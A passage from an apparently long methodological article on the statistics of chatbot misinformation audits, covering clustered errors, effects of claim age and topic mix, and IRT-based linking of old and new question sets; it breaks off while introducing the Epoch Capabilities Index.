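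| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample per round | z for 18% → 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 122 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 77 | 2.4 |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 9.7 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 15.5 | 19 | 1.2 |

The change is not statistically significant once r exceeds about 0.17. When r is 0.3, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 39.

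By the same arithmetic, a larger panel would reduce the standard error only slightly. At a rate of 35% and an r of 0.3, one round has a standard error of 8.6 points. Doubling the panel to twenty chatbots lowers it to 8.4, while doubling the number of claims to twenty lowers it to 6.1.

### How large r might be

The value of 0.3 for r is an assumption, because NewsGuard does not publish the response-level data needed to calculate it. Other AI tests give an idea of the range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions. The clustered error was 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages, and 3 times as large on DROP, which has about sixteen questions per passage. Using the design effect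 to work backwards from these ratios gives r values of very roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a wider range of correlations, from 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project to about 0.74 between variants of one school maths problem. When a small model answered 100 maths problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a naive 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

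Each of these correlations describes a single model. An audit pools different chatbots and prompt styles, which probably lowers r. For example, a chatbot may debunk a hoax when asked about it neutrally but still write a propaganda article about it when given a malign prompt. It is therefore quite possible that r is below 0.17, which would make the rise statistically significant.

NewsGuard could settle this from its own archive, which covers more than a hundred claims. Qiu found that past results from ten systems could predict how much a typical other system's scores would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers always report the number of clusters and the correlation within them. A single round is a weak basis for estimating r. In Qiu's test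 with ten templates, even intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. An analyst who estimates the error from ten claims per round should also use a stricter cutoff, 2.10 instead of 1.96. With that cutoff, the rise loses significance at an r of about 0.15.

All of these formulas assume that the claims are a random sample, but NewsGuard's editors choose them, so the true error could be larger or smaller than the formulas give. Covering politics, health and business in every round makes the rounds more alike than random draws would be. But if the editors' idea of a good test claim shifts over the year, the score can change for a reason that the standard errors don't include.

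Sampling matters here because a headline about whether AI can tell fact from falsehood is about hoaxes in general. The chatbots did repeat more falsehoods on the second set of claims, but that result only describes those twenty claims. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts ignoring sampling when the particular questions are all that matters, as in a driving theory test with published questions.

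### How much the series normally moves

NewsGuard's published series allows a rough check without a value for r. Eleven general rounds from July 2024 to August 2025 have exact scores, which gives ten changes from one round to the next. By the naive formula, six of these changes are significant at the 5% level, three rises and three falls. It is much more likely that the formula understates the error than that the chatbots got better and worse at telling fact from falsehood so often in thirteen months.

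The typical change between neighbouring rounds (the root mean square) was about 9 points, compared with the 3.5 that the naive formula predicts. If chance in the choice of claims caused all this movement, r would be about 0.18. The rise of 17 points is 1.9 times the typical change, so it is almost exactly on the borderline of significance.

The estimate of chance movement is crude because it rests on ten overlapping changes, and it could easily be off by a third. Some of the movement may reflect real changes in the chatbots, which would make the estimate too high. The ten changes also include the jump from July to August 2025, which accounts for most of the rise under test. Without that jump, the ratio is 2.2.

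The check captures differences in difficulty between months, which the design effect misses. Claims from the same month share that month's news, so a whole round can be easy or hard. NewsGuard suggested this explanation when the fail rate dropped in July 2025, a month with fewer fast-moving events. Measuring how much months differ requires data from more than one round.

### One chatbot's score

NewsGuard named individual chatbots for the first time in August 2025. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard said a year of audits had made the company-specific data robust enough to draw conclusions. But each named score comes from a single round of 30 prompts on ten claims, while a year of rounds would cover about a hundred claims per chatbot.

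For samples this small, the usual interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. Its width falls to zero when a system gets every question right or every question wrong, as it does for Perplexity's 0% in August 2024. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, or a Bayesian one.

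The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, first as if the 30 responses were independent and then with an assumed r of 0.3. With three responses per claim, that r gives a design effect of 1.6 and an effective sample size of about 19.

| Chatbot and round | False responses | Interval if independent | Interval with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | 3 of 30 | 3–26% | 3–31% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 12 of 30 | 25–58% | 21–62% |
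| Perplexity, August 2025 | 14 of 30 | 30–64% | 27–68% |
| Pi, August 2025 | 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 35–76% |
| Perplexity, August 2024 | 0 of 30 | 0–11% | 0–17% |

The correlation could be higher for one chatbot than for the whole panel. If ChatGPT always gave the same verdict on all three prompts about a claim, its correlation would be 1 and its interval would run from 17% to 69%.

Perplexity's rise stands out because the intervals for its two rounds do not overlap, and z is about 3.4 if r is 0.3. But it is the largest of ten changes, and the largest of ten will often look impressive by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. Perplexity's rise meets the threshold for ten comparisons if r is 0.3, but not if r is 1. Even if chance cannot explain the rise, it could reflect harder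 hoaxes.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

Claude's and ChatGPT's intervals overlap, but that is not the right test of the difference between them, because both chatbots answered the same prompts. A hard claim tends to raise both scores, and this shared part cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For two systems A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

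where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the systems tend to fail on the same questions. If their variances are equal and the correlation between their results is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. When the two question sets have nothing in common, as in NewsGuard's two Augusts, there is no covariance to subtract.

Wang calculates how large a gap between two models must be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points, or by 8 if the tester pairs their results problem by problem. If the tester also averages many answers to each problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

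Asking each question several times helps much more when comparing two rounds than when estimating one round's score. Comparing the rounds question by question removes most of the variation between questions, so randomness in the models' answers makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang found that in paired comparisons this randomness usually adds more noise than the variation between questions does.

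Counting claims is still necessary in a paired comparison. Suppose ChatGPT gives false responses to 12 prompts, including the 3 on which Claude failed, so the two chatbots differ on 9 prompts, all in Claude's favour. If the 9 prompts concern nine different claims, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 0.4% of the time. If they are all the prompts for just three claims, the figure is 25%.

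*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured clustering in paired differences on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with 14 subjects. Across nine pairs of closely ranked models, the median correlation within subjects was 0.001. But a subject has about 859 questions, so the median design effect was still 1.9. For one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mostly from particular subjects.

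An auditor could pair the responses by giving two versions of the same ten chatbots the same ten claims on the same day. Suppose the rates are again 18% and 35%, the two versions' responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, and the differences have a correlation of 0.05 within a claim. The standard error of the change is then about 4.7 points and z is about 3.7, compared with 1.5 for the same number of responses to separate claims with r at 0.3. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered errors to more than two models, which suits an audit of a panel of chatbots.

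The auditor can also test a version against itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared two independent samples from the same model, so any apparent change was noise. The main tests used six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent tests. This procedure measures how much randomness in answers and scoring contributes to apparent change, but not the effect of using a new set of claims.

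### Looking at every round

At a 5% significance level, a comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. An organisation that tests after every round makes many comparisons. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with twenty it is about 64%.

False alarms are more likely when readers can choose which rounds to compare. If eleven rounds differ only by chance, the highest and lowest will differ "significantly" about two times in three, even with the correct standard error. With the naive standard error and an r of 0.3, a single comparison planned in advance gives a false alarm 53% of the time.

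Lin advises researchers to fix the number of comparisons and the rule for stopping before they collect data. Monitoring methods can also keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% however often an auditor checks, but they set a higher threshold for each check. If the typical movement of about 9 points in NewsGuard's series is the measure of chance, the threshold for one comparison planned in advance is about 17 points. This is the fairer threshold for NewsGuard's headline, because comparing the same month a year apart is a natural choice to plan. The reported rise just about reaches it. If someone can pick any two of the eleven rounds, the threshold is about 28 points. The widest gap in the series falls short of that, at 22 points between August and September 2024 (both 18%) and December (40%).

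## What happens when the questions and the news change

Chance would have little effect on an audit that tested hundreds of claims per round. The false-claim rate could still rise because the questions or the news changed, even if the chatbots stayed the same. Auditors can keep the same questions or write new ones, but both choices complicate comparisons between rounds.

The right answers to fixed questions change over time. In its daily tests, Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. An auditor who kept an old answer key would mark up-to-date answers as false. Old questions also tend to get easier. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data. The questions can leak too. Full Fact published the 22 questions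 it scored by hand, along with its benchmark answers, so readers can check the scoring, but a developer's web crawler can also collect them.

Developers may also fix the particular failures they hear about. NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, and those queries no longer produce a summary. There would be fewer failures in a retest with the same queries, though Microsoft's system may be no better at recognising propaganda.

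New questions avoid these problems, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are compared with the old ones.

### New questions, new topics and new evidence

Three changes usually happen together, and each needs a different remedy. First, a new hoax may be more convincing than the one it replaces, even on the same subject, but such differences tend to average out as the number of claims grows. Second, a shift in topics, say from health to war, can make a whole round harder, so its effect does not average out. Third, the evidence online about a claim can change while the question stays the same, so the date of the test can affect the result.

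In June 2025, NewsGuard wrote that the Israel-Iran war and other breaking stories had produced a high percentage of false answers because reliable information was "often scarce or delayed". Six of the 11 chatbots accepted the most widely repeated falsehood, that Chinese cargo planes had flown to Iran. The claim was based on a screenshot from a flight-tracking site. NewsGuard's analysts checked the flight history and found that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace. The tracking site confirmed this, and the airline, Cargolux, published a denial.

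Six out of 11 is 55%, about twice the false-claim rate for the whole round. If the chatbots did as badly on the other two prompts about the plane, replacing that claim with a hoax they repeat 10% of the time would have lowered the round's rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

It is less clear that the news made the June round unusually hard overall. The false-claim rate was 28.2% in April and 28.5% in June. Either the chatbots had improved since April and harder news hid the improvement, or June's claims were no harder for them. The totals alone don't show which. Rates by topic would help if each were based on several claims.

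### Data voids

Sadeghi attributes many chatbot failures to data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists online. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. But several repeated an invented story about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Few reliable pages mentioned anyone of that name, so the chatbots had little to draw on except the Russian story.

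The question about the cargo plane was hard for a different reason. Reputable outlets had covered the story, and some of them were wrong. An auditor who judged difficulty by counting articles from trusted sources would have expected the question to be easy.

Chatbots depend heavily on what their search tools find. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no adequate source or found one with different details. Turning off web search lowered the models' accuracy on questions about the US and Canada by 31 to 46 points. These were ordinary factual questions, but there is little reason to expect chatbots to depend less on search when asked about a hoax a few days old.

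### The age of a claim

In the first days after a hoax appears, a search may return little else. Fact-checks and official denials follow, so the same chatbot will usually do better if the auditor waits. NewsGuard tested the cargo-plane claim six days after it first appeared. Its rule is to test claims in the month they are spreading, so the delay can range from a day to several weeks.

That range is wide enough to create a false trend. In the invented example below, the chatbots behave identically in both rounds, and only the ages of the ten claims differ.

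| Age of claim when tested | False-claim rate | Claims in round A | Claims in round B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 days | 45% | 2 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 days | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| More than 7 days | 15% | 5 | 2 |
| Whole round | | 25.5% | 34.5% |

The 9-point rise is about as large as the typical movement between neighbouring rounds in NewsGuard's series.

Suzgun and colleagues kept the delay nearly constant. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected each day's BBC articles, wrote questions from them and ran all the models in parallel, aiming for 3 pm local time in each of six regions. Average accuracy across the models was 88%, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 1.3 points, no more than would be expected by chance from using 150 new questions a day. This shows that scores can stay stable when the questions change, although stability is much easier to achieve with two weeks of multiple-choice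 questions from one news organisation than with a year of hoaxes.

An auditor who tests chatbots on hoaxes could test each claim at the same age, such as 72 hours after its first known appearance, instead of testing ten claims of different ages on one day. This requires a written rule for dating a claim, since a hoax may circulate in a small Telegram channel for weeks before it spreads more widely. A second test at 30 days would show how well the chatbots use corrections once they exist. The auditor should also record whether a debunk had been published when each claim was tested, because this can differ between claims of the same age.

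### Why two audits of Russian propaganda disagreed

In a March 2025 report, separate from that month's regular round, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. It presented the result as evidence of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models will absorb them. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and got a far lower figure.

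On 22 April, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the disinformation. Gemini gave 14 of them, which was 13.5% of its responses.

The researchers also measured how often repeated answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim. The figure was 3–4% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and 17% for Gemini. The first three rates are low largely because those chatbots rarely failed. They supported disinformation in about 2% of their responses, so repeated answers would have differed only about 4% of the time even if the failures had been completely random. The low rates therefore don't mean that a chatbot that fails on a hoax once will nearly always fail on it again.

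Thirty-four responses cited Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. All 34 answered prompts about obscure claims, either taken from NewsGuard's report or modelled on stories found only on Pravda sites. The researchers argue that successful grooming should have produced such citations across all kinds of prompts, and that data voids are therefore the better explanation. They acknowledge that a campaign could deliberately target voids, and 13 prompts are too few to settle the question. For comparing scores over time, the cause matters less than the difference in results between obscure and well-known claims.

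The audits differed in nearly every design choice, so the difference between 33% and 5% need not be a contradiction. Alyukov and colleagues printed their prompts in an appendix, *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025). The prompt styles in the table's March column are the ones NewsGuard normally uses.

| Design choice | March report | April audit | Likely effect on the April figure |
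|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Five prompts from NewsGuard's report, three on widely debunked claims, five on very specific ones | Lower for the widely debunked claims |
| Prompt style | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral questions only | Much lower |
| Answer format | Ordinary questions and requests | "Yes" or "no", then an explanation, then sources with links | Unclear |
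| Chatbots | Ten | Four | Unclear |
| Date | Before the report appeared | Weeks after it appeared | Lower |
| Scoring | Caveated repetition counts as false under NewsGuard's usual rule | Only confirming the claim counts | Lower |
| Access | Settings may differ | Web versions, from the UK and Switzerland | Unclear |
| Repeats | Normally one response per prompt from each chatbot | Eight per prompt from each chatbot | None on average |

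Prompt style could explain most of the gap. VOA reported that malign prompts produced around 70% of the repeated falsehoods in NewsGuard's regular audits. If the same was true in March, removing those prompts would have cut the rate from 33% to about 15%, and removing the leading prompts as well would probably have lowered it further. Suzgun and colleagues found that false premises can greatly reduce accuracy. Four chatbots that answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19–70% correctly when the questions contained altered facts.

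The scoring is harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted claims as repeated falsehoods even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation, and published neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme. Without the original responses, outsiders can't work out how much of the 33% comes from flagged claims. Refusals are less likely to explain the difference between the two figures, because they aren't counted as repeated falsehoods in either one.

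Chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain the gap either. Even if the 32 responses to each prompt carried no more information than one, leaving 13 independent results, the 95% interval around 5% would run from about 1% to 30%. But NewsGuard's figure also has a margin of error, so chance may have contributed.

### NewsGuard's answer to failed replications

NewsGuard says that anyone who repeats its audits weeks or months later "will likely produce different outputs", and that this does not show that the original was flawed. This is a good defence, since new debunks appear in the meantime and developers update their systems. Five of the April prompts came from NewsGuard's report, so anyone searching for those claims in April could find a page debunking them. NewsGuard's own results also changed quickly. Its May 2025 edition, also on Pravda claims, had a 24% fail rate, which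 implies a false-claim rate at least 9 points below the March figure.

NewsGuard uses timing to explain why an outside replication got different results, but the same argument weakens comparisons between its own rounds. If a few weeks can change the result for the same claims, part of the difference between August 2024 and August 2025 may depend on how soon analysts tested each hoax. Testing within the month limits the delay but doesn't make it equal. If developers' updates can change the answers within weeks, a single round is also weak evidence about a whole year.

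The defence also makes old scores difficult to check, because anyone using it can always tell a critic who gets a different result that the web has changed since the test. NewsGuard offers researchers prompts on request, including "fresher false narratives". Outsiders can use these to see whether chatbots still fail on recent hoaxes, but to confirm a score from last year they would need the stored responses and copies of the pages the chatbots cited.

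### Two tests with a built-in comparison

Full Fact asked models about each claim just before publishing its fact check and again afterward, which came close to isolating the effect of new evidence. In August 2026, it reported 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some errors were made by several models, so counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after.

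Six of those seven were errors that persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, still said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. The seventh was new. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact did not specify exact versions of ChatGPT or Grok, so their developers could have changed the models between the two tests. It named the three Gemini versions it tested, which gave 28 wrong answers in the first test and four in the second. The fact checks are the most likely cause of most of that fall. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. That may well have raised the number of errors, but both tests used links, so it is a weaker objection to the comparison.

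The test can't yet show whether chatbots are improving from month to month, because the article gives the number of errors but not the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate. An answer missing from the second list of errors may not have been correct, either, because the model may have declined to answer. A longer series would also need to account for timing. Full Fact asks the questions just before publication, so if its reporters became faster, they would be testing newer claims.

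NPR and NewsGuard made a different kind of comparison, putting the same 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). The search engines' AI summaries left falsehoods unchallenged most often, followed by the ordinary search results and then the chatbots.

The test had only one round, so it can't show a trend. Its claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were much older than the claims in a normal NewsGuard round. That probably made them easier to debunk.

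The search results could be valuable if NPR repeats the test, because they show roughly what a user could have found on the same day without a chatbot. If chatbots and search results both got worse on a new set of narratives, poorer coverage of those narratives would be a likely explanation. If only the chatbots got worse, a change in the chatbots would be the first explanation to check. This comparison is imperfect because search engines change too, and a chatbot may use an index that ordinary users never see. NPR would also have to allow for changes in which queries produce an AI summary. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 queries, and Bing for fewer than half.

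### Keeping topics and evidence comparable

The simplest way to control for topic is a quota that fixes the number of claims on each subject in every round. NewsGuard already spreads its claims across broad subjects, but "international affairs" may mean a week-old war in one round and a long-running dispute in the next. The quotas should therefore also reflect features that plausibly affect difficulty, such as whether the event is still unfolding and whether established outlets have repeated the falsehood. Pictures may need their own quota. Of the 33 entries on Full Fact's list of errors before publication, 27 concern images or video, though it's impossible to tell whether these were harder without knowing how many questions involved images.

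If half the hoaxes in circulation concern a new war, an audit with a quota that limits war to a fifth of its claims no longer represents the news. Auditors should let the mix of topics follow the news if they want to know how chatbots handle current falsehoods, and hold it fixed if they want to compare rounds. Publishing results by topic lets them do both with the same data.

To control for changes in the evidence, the auditor can store the search results and pages available at the time of the test. The auditor can then give the same pages to an old and a new model to see which handles them better, even if the web has since changed. A serious limitation is that this test skips the stage of finding sources, where most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues found arose. A chatbot could score better on it and still give users more falsehoods because its live search had deteriorated. Stored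 pages therefore work best alongside a live test, where they can help explain a change in the score.

If the topic mix has already changed, the auditor can reweight the rounds by calculating a false-claim rate for each topic and averaging those rates with the same weights in every round. Suzgun and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared regions. Their chatbots scored 79% on questions from BBC Hindi and 89–91% on those from the five other services. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, on which the models scored lower in every region. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they compared scores on the same topics.

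Reweighting can also reverse a trend. Suppose ten chatbots each answer 30 prompts on ten claims, and a war breaks out between two rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| War claims | 2 claims, 30 of 60 responses false (50%) | 6 claims, 81 of 180 responses false (45%) |
| Other claims | 8 claims, 36 of 240 responses false (15%) | 4 claims, 15 of 120 responses false (12.5%) |
| Published rate | 66 of 300 (22%) | 96 of 300 (32%) |
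| Reweighted to 40% war | 29% | 25.5% |

The published rate rises by 10 points even though the chatbots did better on both kinds of claim. With a weight of 0.4 for war in both rounds, the rate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15 = 29% in the first and 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 25.5% in the second. The rate would also fall with any other fixed weight, because both topic rates fell. If one topic had improved and the other worsened, the direction of the change could depend on the weights, so the auditor should choose them before seeing the results.

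Reweighting removes the reason for reading the published rise as a sign that the chatbots got worse, but it would not prove that they had improved. The 50% for war in the first round comes from only two claims, and reweighting doubles their influence. If responses to the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the 3.5-point fall in the reweighted figures is about 12 points.

The auditor cannot reweight a topic that is missing from one of the rounds, which is a good reason to set minimum quotas in advance. Reweighting also assumes that the claims within a topic are equally hard, on average, in both rounds. If the later war hoaxes were more convincing than the earlier ones, the rates for that topic would reflect both that difference and any change in the chatbots. Separating the two requires questions or systems that both rounds share.

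## Linking old and new question sets

When exam candidates score lower than the previous year's, either they know less or the exam was harder. Exam boards can tell which if the two years have something in common. They use the common part to convert scores on one exam into scores on the other, a method called equating.

Equating works only if both question sets measure the same trait. A set on health hoaxes and a set on state propaganda may not. The sets should also be about equally reliable, meaning that chance affects their scores to a similar degree. A weak chatbot is much more likely to get a top score by luck on ten claims than on a hundred, so the same score means different things on the two sets even if their questions are equally hard on average. Analysts can still put such sets on one scale, but "linking" is a more accurate term for this than "equating". Equating also requires that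 the sets share some questions or that some of the same chatbots answer both.

### Shared questions and shared systems

The simplest design for linking two tests in education doesn't require them to share any questions. If an exam board splits its candidates at random and gives each half a different test, the halves are equally able, so any difference in average score comes from the tests. An auditor comparing chatbots from 2024 and 2025 can't assume they are equally truthful, because the audit is meant to find out whether they are.

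When two groups may differ in ability, exam boards usually give both the same set of anchor questions. If the later group does worse on the anchors, it is weaker. If it does equally well on the anchors but worse on the other questions, its other questions were harder. Anchors work better in tests of lasting knowledge than in news audits, because old hoaxes tend to get easier over time.

Exam boards without anchors sometimes adjust for background information such as school grades. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) simulated a case in which the background information was a score from another test that had two versions. Ignoring a difference in difficulty between those versions biased the result. An auditor who adjusted for chatbots' scores on a general benchmark would have the same problem if its owners had revised it in the meantime.

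The remaining option is to give the same test-takers both tests. This is rarely practical with people, because they tire, they learn from the first test, and last year's candidates have since had another year of school. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that language models have none of these problems, so every model can answer every question. A model with fixed weights also stays the same from one year's test to the next. An auditor who keeps such a model as a reference can measure how much harder the new questions are for it without asking the old questions again.

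### A worked example

Suppose an old system avoids falsehoods on 82% of the old questions and a new system does so on 65% of the new ones. These figures are NewsGuard's two August false-claim rates (18% and 35%) subtracted from 100%, with each panel treated as a single system. Suppose the auditor then runs the old system on the new questions and it scores 60%, an invented figure.

| | Old questions | New questions |
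|---|---|---|
| Old system | 82% (1.52 logits) | 60% (0.41 logits) |
| New system | 85% predicted (1.73 logits) | 65% (0.62 logits) |

The old system has not changed, so its drop from 1.52 to 0.41 logits means the new questions are 1.52 − 0.41 = 1.11 logits harder. On those questions, the new system scores 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 logits higher than the old one. Adding this to the old system's 1.52 gives 1.73, which corresponds to a predicted score of 85% on the old questions, a small improvement rather than the 17-point fall in the raw scores.

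The gain of 0.21 depends only on the two scores in the right-hand column. An auditor needs the 82% to work out how much harder the questions became and what the new system would have scored on the old ones. An auditor who only wants to know which system is better can run both on the new questions and ignore the old set.

If the old system is no longer available, another reference system can link the two question sets, though less precisely. Suppose this third system scores 75% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. The new set is then 1.10 logits harder, and the new system is estimated to be 0.20 logits better than the old one. Because this estimate uses four measured scores instead of two, its standard error is about 0.26 logits with 300 independent responses behind each score, compared with 0.17 for the direct comparison.

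The calculation assumes the Rasch model, in which a given difference in ability produces the same difference in logits on every question. It also assumes that the questions within each set are about equally difficult, because the logit of an average score is not the average of the logits. Suppose the old system avoids falsehoods 90% of the time on half of the new questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. To reach 65%, the new system would have to be about 0.33 logits better, so the simple calculation would understate the gain by about a third. Fitting the Rasch model to individual questions avoids this error.

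The sampling error is a bigger problem. With 300 responses per panel on ten claims, and the same correlations as in the earlier example of pairing two chatbot versions, the standard error of the gain is about 0.22 logits, as large as the gain itself. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so an auditor could not announce an improvement on this evidence. But the published percentages, read as a change in the systems, imply a loss of 0.9 logits. Rerunning the old system would be enough to reject a decline of that size, because it is far outside the interval.

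### Converting one scale to another

With several shared systems, an analyst can fit the Rasch model to each round separately and then look for the conversion between the two scales. Each scale has its own arbitrary zero, so a single shift is enough. Mean linking calculates it as

B = mean ability of the shared systems on the old scale − their mean ability on the new scale

and adds B to every ability and difficulty from the new round. If each scale in the worked example has its zero at the difficulty of its own question set, the old system is at 1.52 on one and 0.41 on the other. B is 1.11, and the new system moves from 0.62 to 1.73. With anchor questions the procedure is the same, except that the analyst averages the difficulties of the shared questions.

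Some questions separate strong systems from weak ones better than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b. For a system of ability θ,

P(no falsehood) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Fluid Benchmarking*, a paper on adaptive testing from the US research institute Ai2, uses "discrimination" (*a*) to mean how sharply a question distinguishes between systems. A question about a hoax has a high *a* if nearly every weak chatbot repeats the hoax and nearly every strong one debunks it. The Rasch model fixes *a* at 1 for all questions.

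The extra parameter affects the result of the worked example. If the new questions discriminated half as sharply as the old ones, the new system's lead of 0.21 logits on them would equal 0.43 logits on the old scale, and its predicted score would be 87% instead of 85%. Detecting this requires at least two reference systems of different ability, so that we can check whether the gap between them shrinks on the new questions.

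Under the two-parameter model the unit of the scale is arbitrary as well as its zero. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, write the conversion with two constants, a stretch A and a shift B:

θ(old scale) = A·θ(new scale) + B

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by A. The product a(θ − b) then stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. Mean-sigma linking chooses A and B so that the shared systems have the same average and the same spread on both scales:

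A = SD(old)/SD(new), B = mean(old) − A·mean(new)

Suppose four reference systems have abilities of 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 on the old scale and −0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 on the new one. They are 1.5 times as spread out on the old scale, so A is 1.5 and B is 1.1 − 1.5 × (−0.1) = 1.25. A new system at 0.7 on the new scale converts to 2.30 on the old one. Mean linking would add 1.2 instead, giving 1.90. The two methods give similar results near the reference systems' average and increasingly different results farther from it, where a new system is quite likely to be.

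With 30 prompts per system, each of those ability estimates has a standard error of about 0.4 logits, as large as the gap between neighbouring systems on the new scale. The difference in spread could easily be noise, so mean linking is the safer choice for an audit of ten chatbots.

Li and colleagues had enough models to use mean-sigma linking. They took results from a public leaderboard and divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions, because fitting everything at once would have been too slow. For *TruthfulQA* they had 627 usable questions in six subsets and 4,635 models. After fitting each subset on its own scale, they aligned the subsets using the models, all of which had answered every question. Their model adds a third parameter, c, for the chance that a weak model gets a question right by guessing:

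P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Putting old and new questions on one scale suits multiple-choice benchmarks better than audits with free-text answers. Once the questions were on one scale, a test that picked questions to suit each model needed about 48 of them to estimate the model's ability. On average, the estimate came within 0.064 of the model's ability on the full *TruthfulQA* set, on a scale from about −3 to 3.

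This shows that common-system linking works with thousands of models, but the subsets came from one benchmark, with no change in the news between them. An experiment on ARC, a set of science questions, came closer to testing change over time. Li and colleagues estimated the question parameters from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used them to score 322 later ones. The old parameters still worked for the newer models, but less well: the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

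Mean-sigma linking uses only difficulties or abilities. Characteristic-curve linking uses each anchor question's whole curve, which gives the expected score at each ability. The analyst chooses A and B to bring the curves from the two rounds as close together as possible. Jewsbury and colleagues, who work on the Duolingo English Test, use a version that limits the influence of the few anchors whose curves don't match and gives more weight to anchors with more responses.

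They also treat the conversion as uncertain. Each round yields many plausible sets of question parameters, and they recalculate A and B for each set, so the error in the link carries through to the final results. For four quarters of Duolingo data, the resulting question locations correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. This result relied on hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter. A chatbot auditor can do something similar on a small scale by resampling whole claims and recalculating the link each time.

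### Fitting both rounds together

Joint calibration does away with the separate conversion. The analyst puts all the responses from both rounds into one dataset and finds the abilities and difficulties that make them most probable, by maximizing

Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if a response avoided a falsehood and 0 if it did not, and p is the model's probability for that system and question. The sum covers only the pairs that someone tested. Gaps do no harm as long as shared systems or questions connect the rounds. Joint calibration uses all the information, including what a shared system's answers to new questions reveal about its ability on old ones.

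The best-known AI example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fitted one two-parameter curve per benchmark to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

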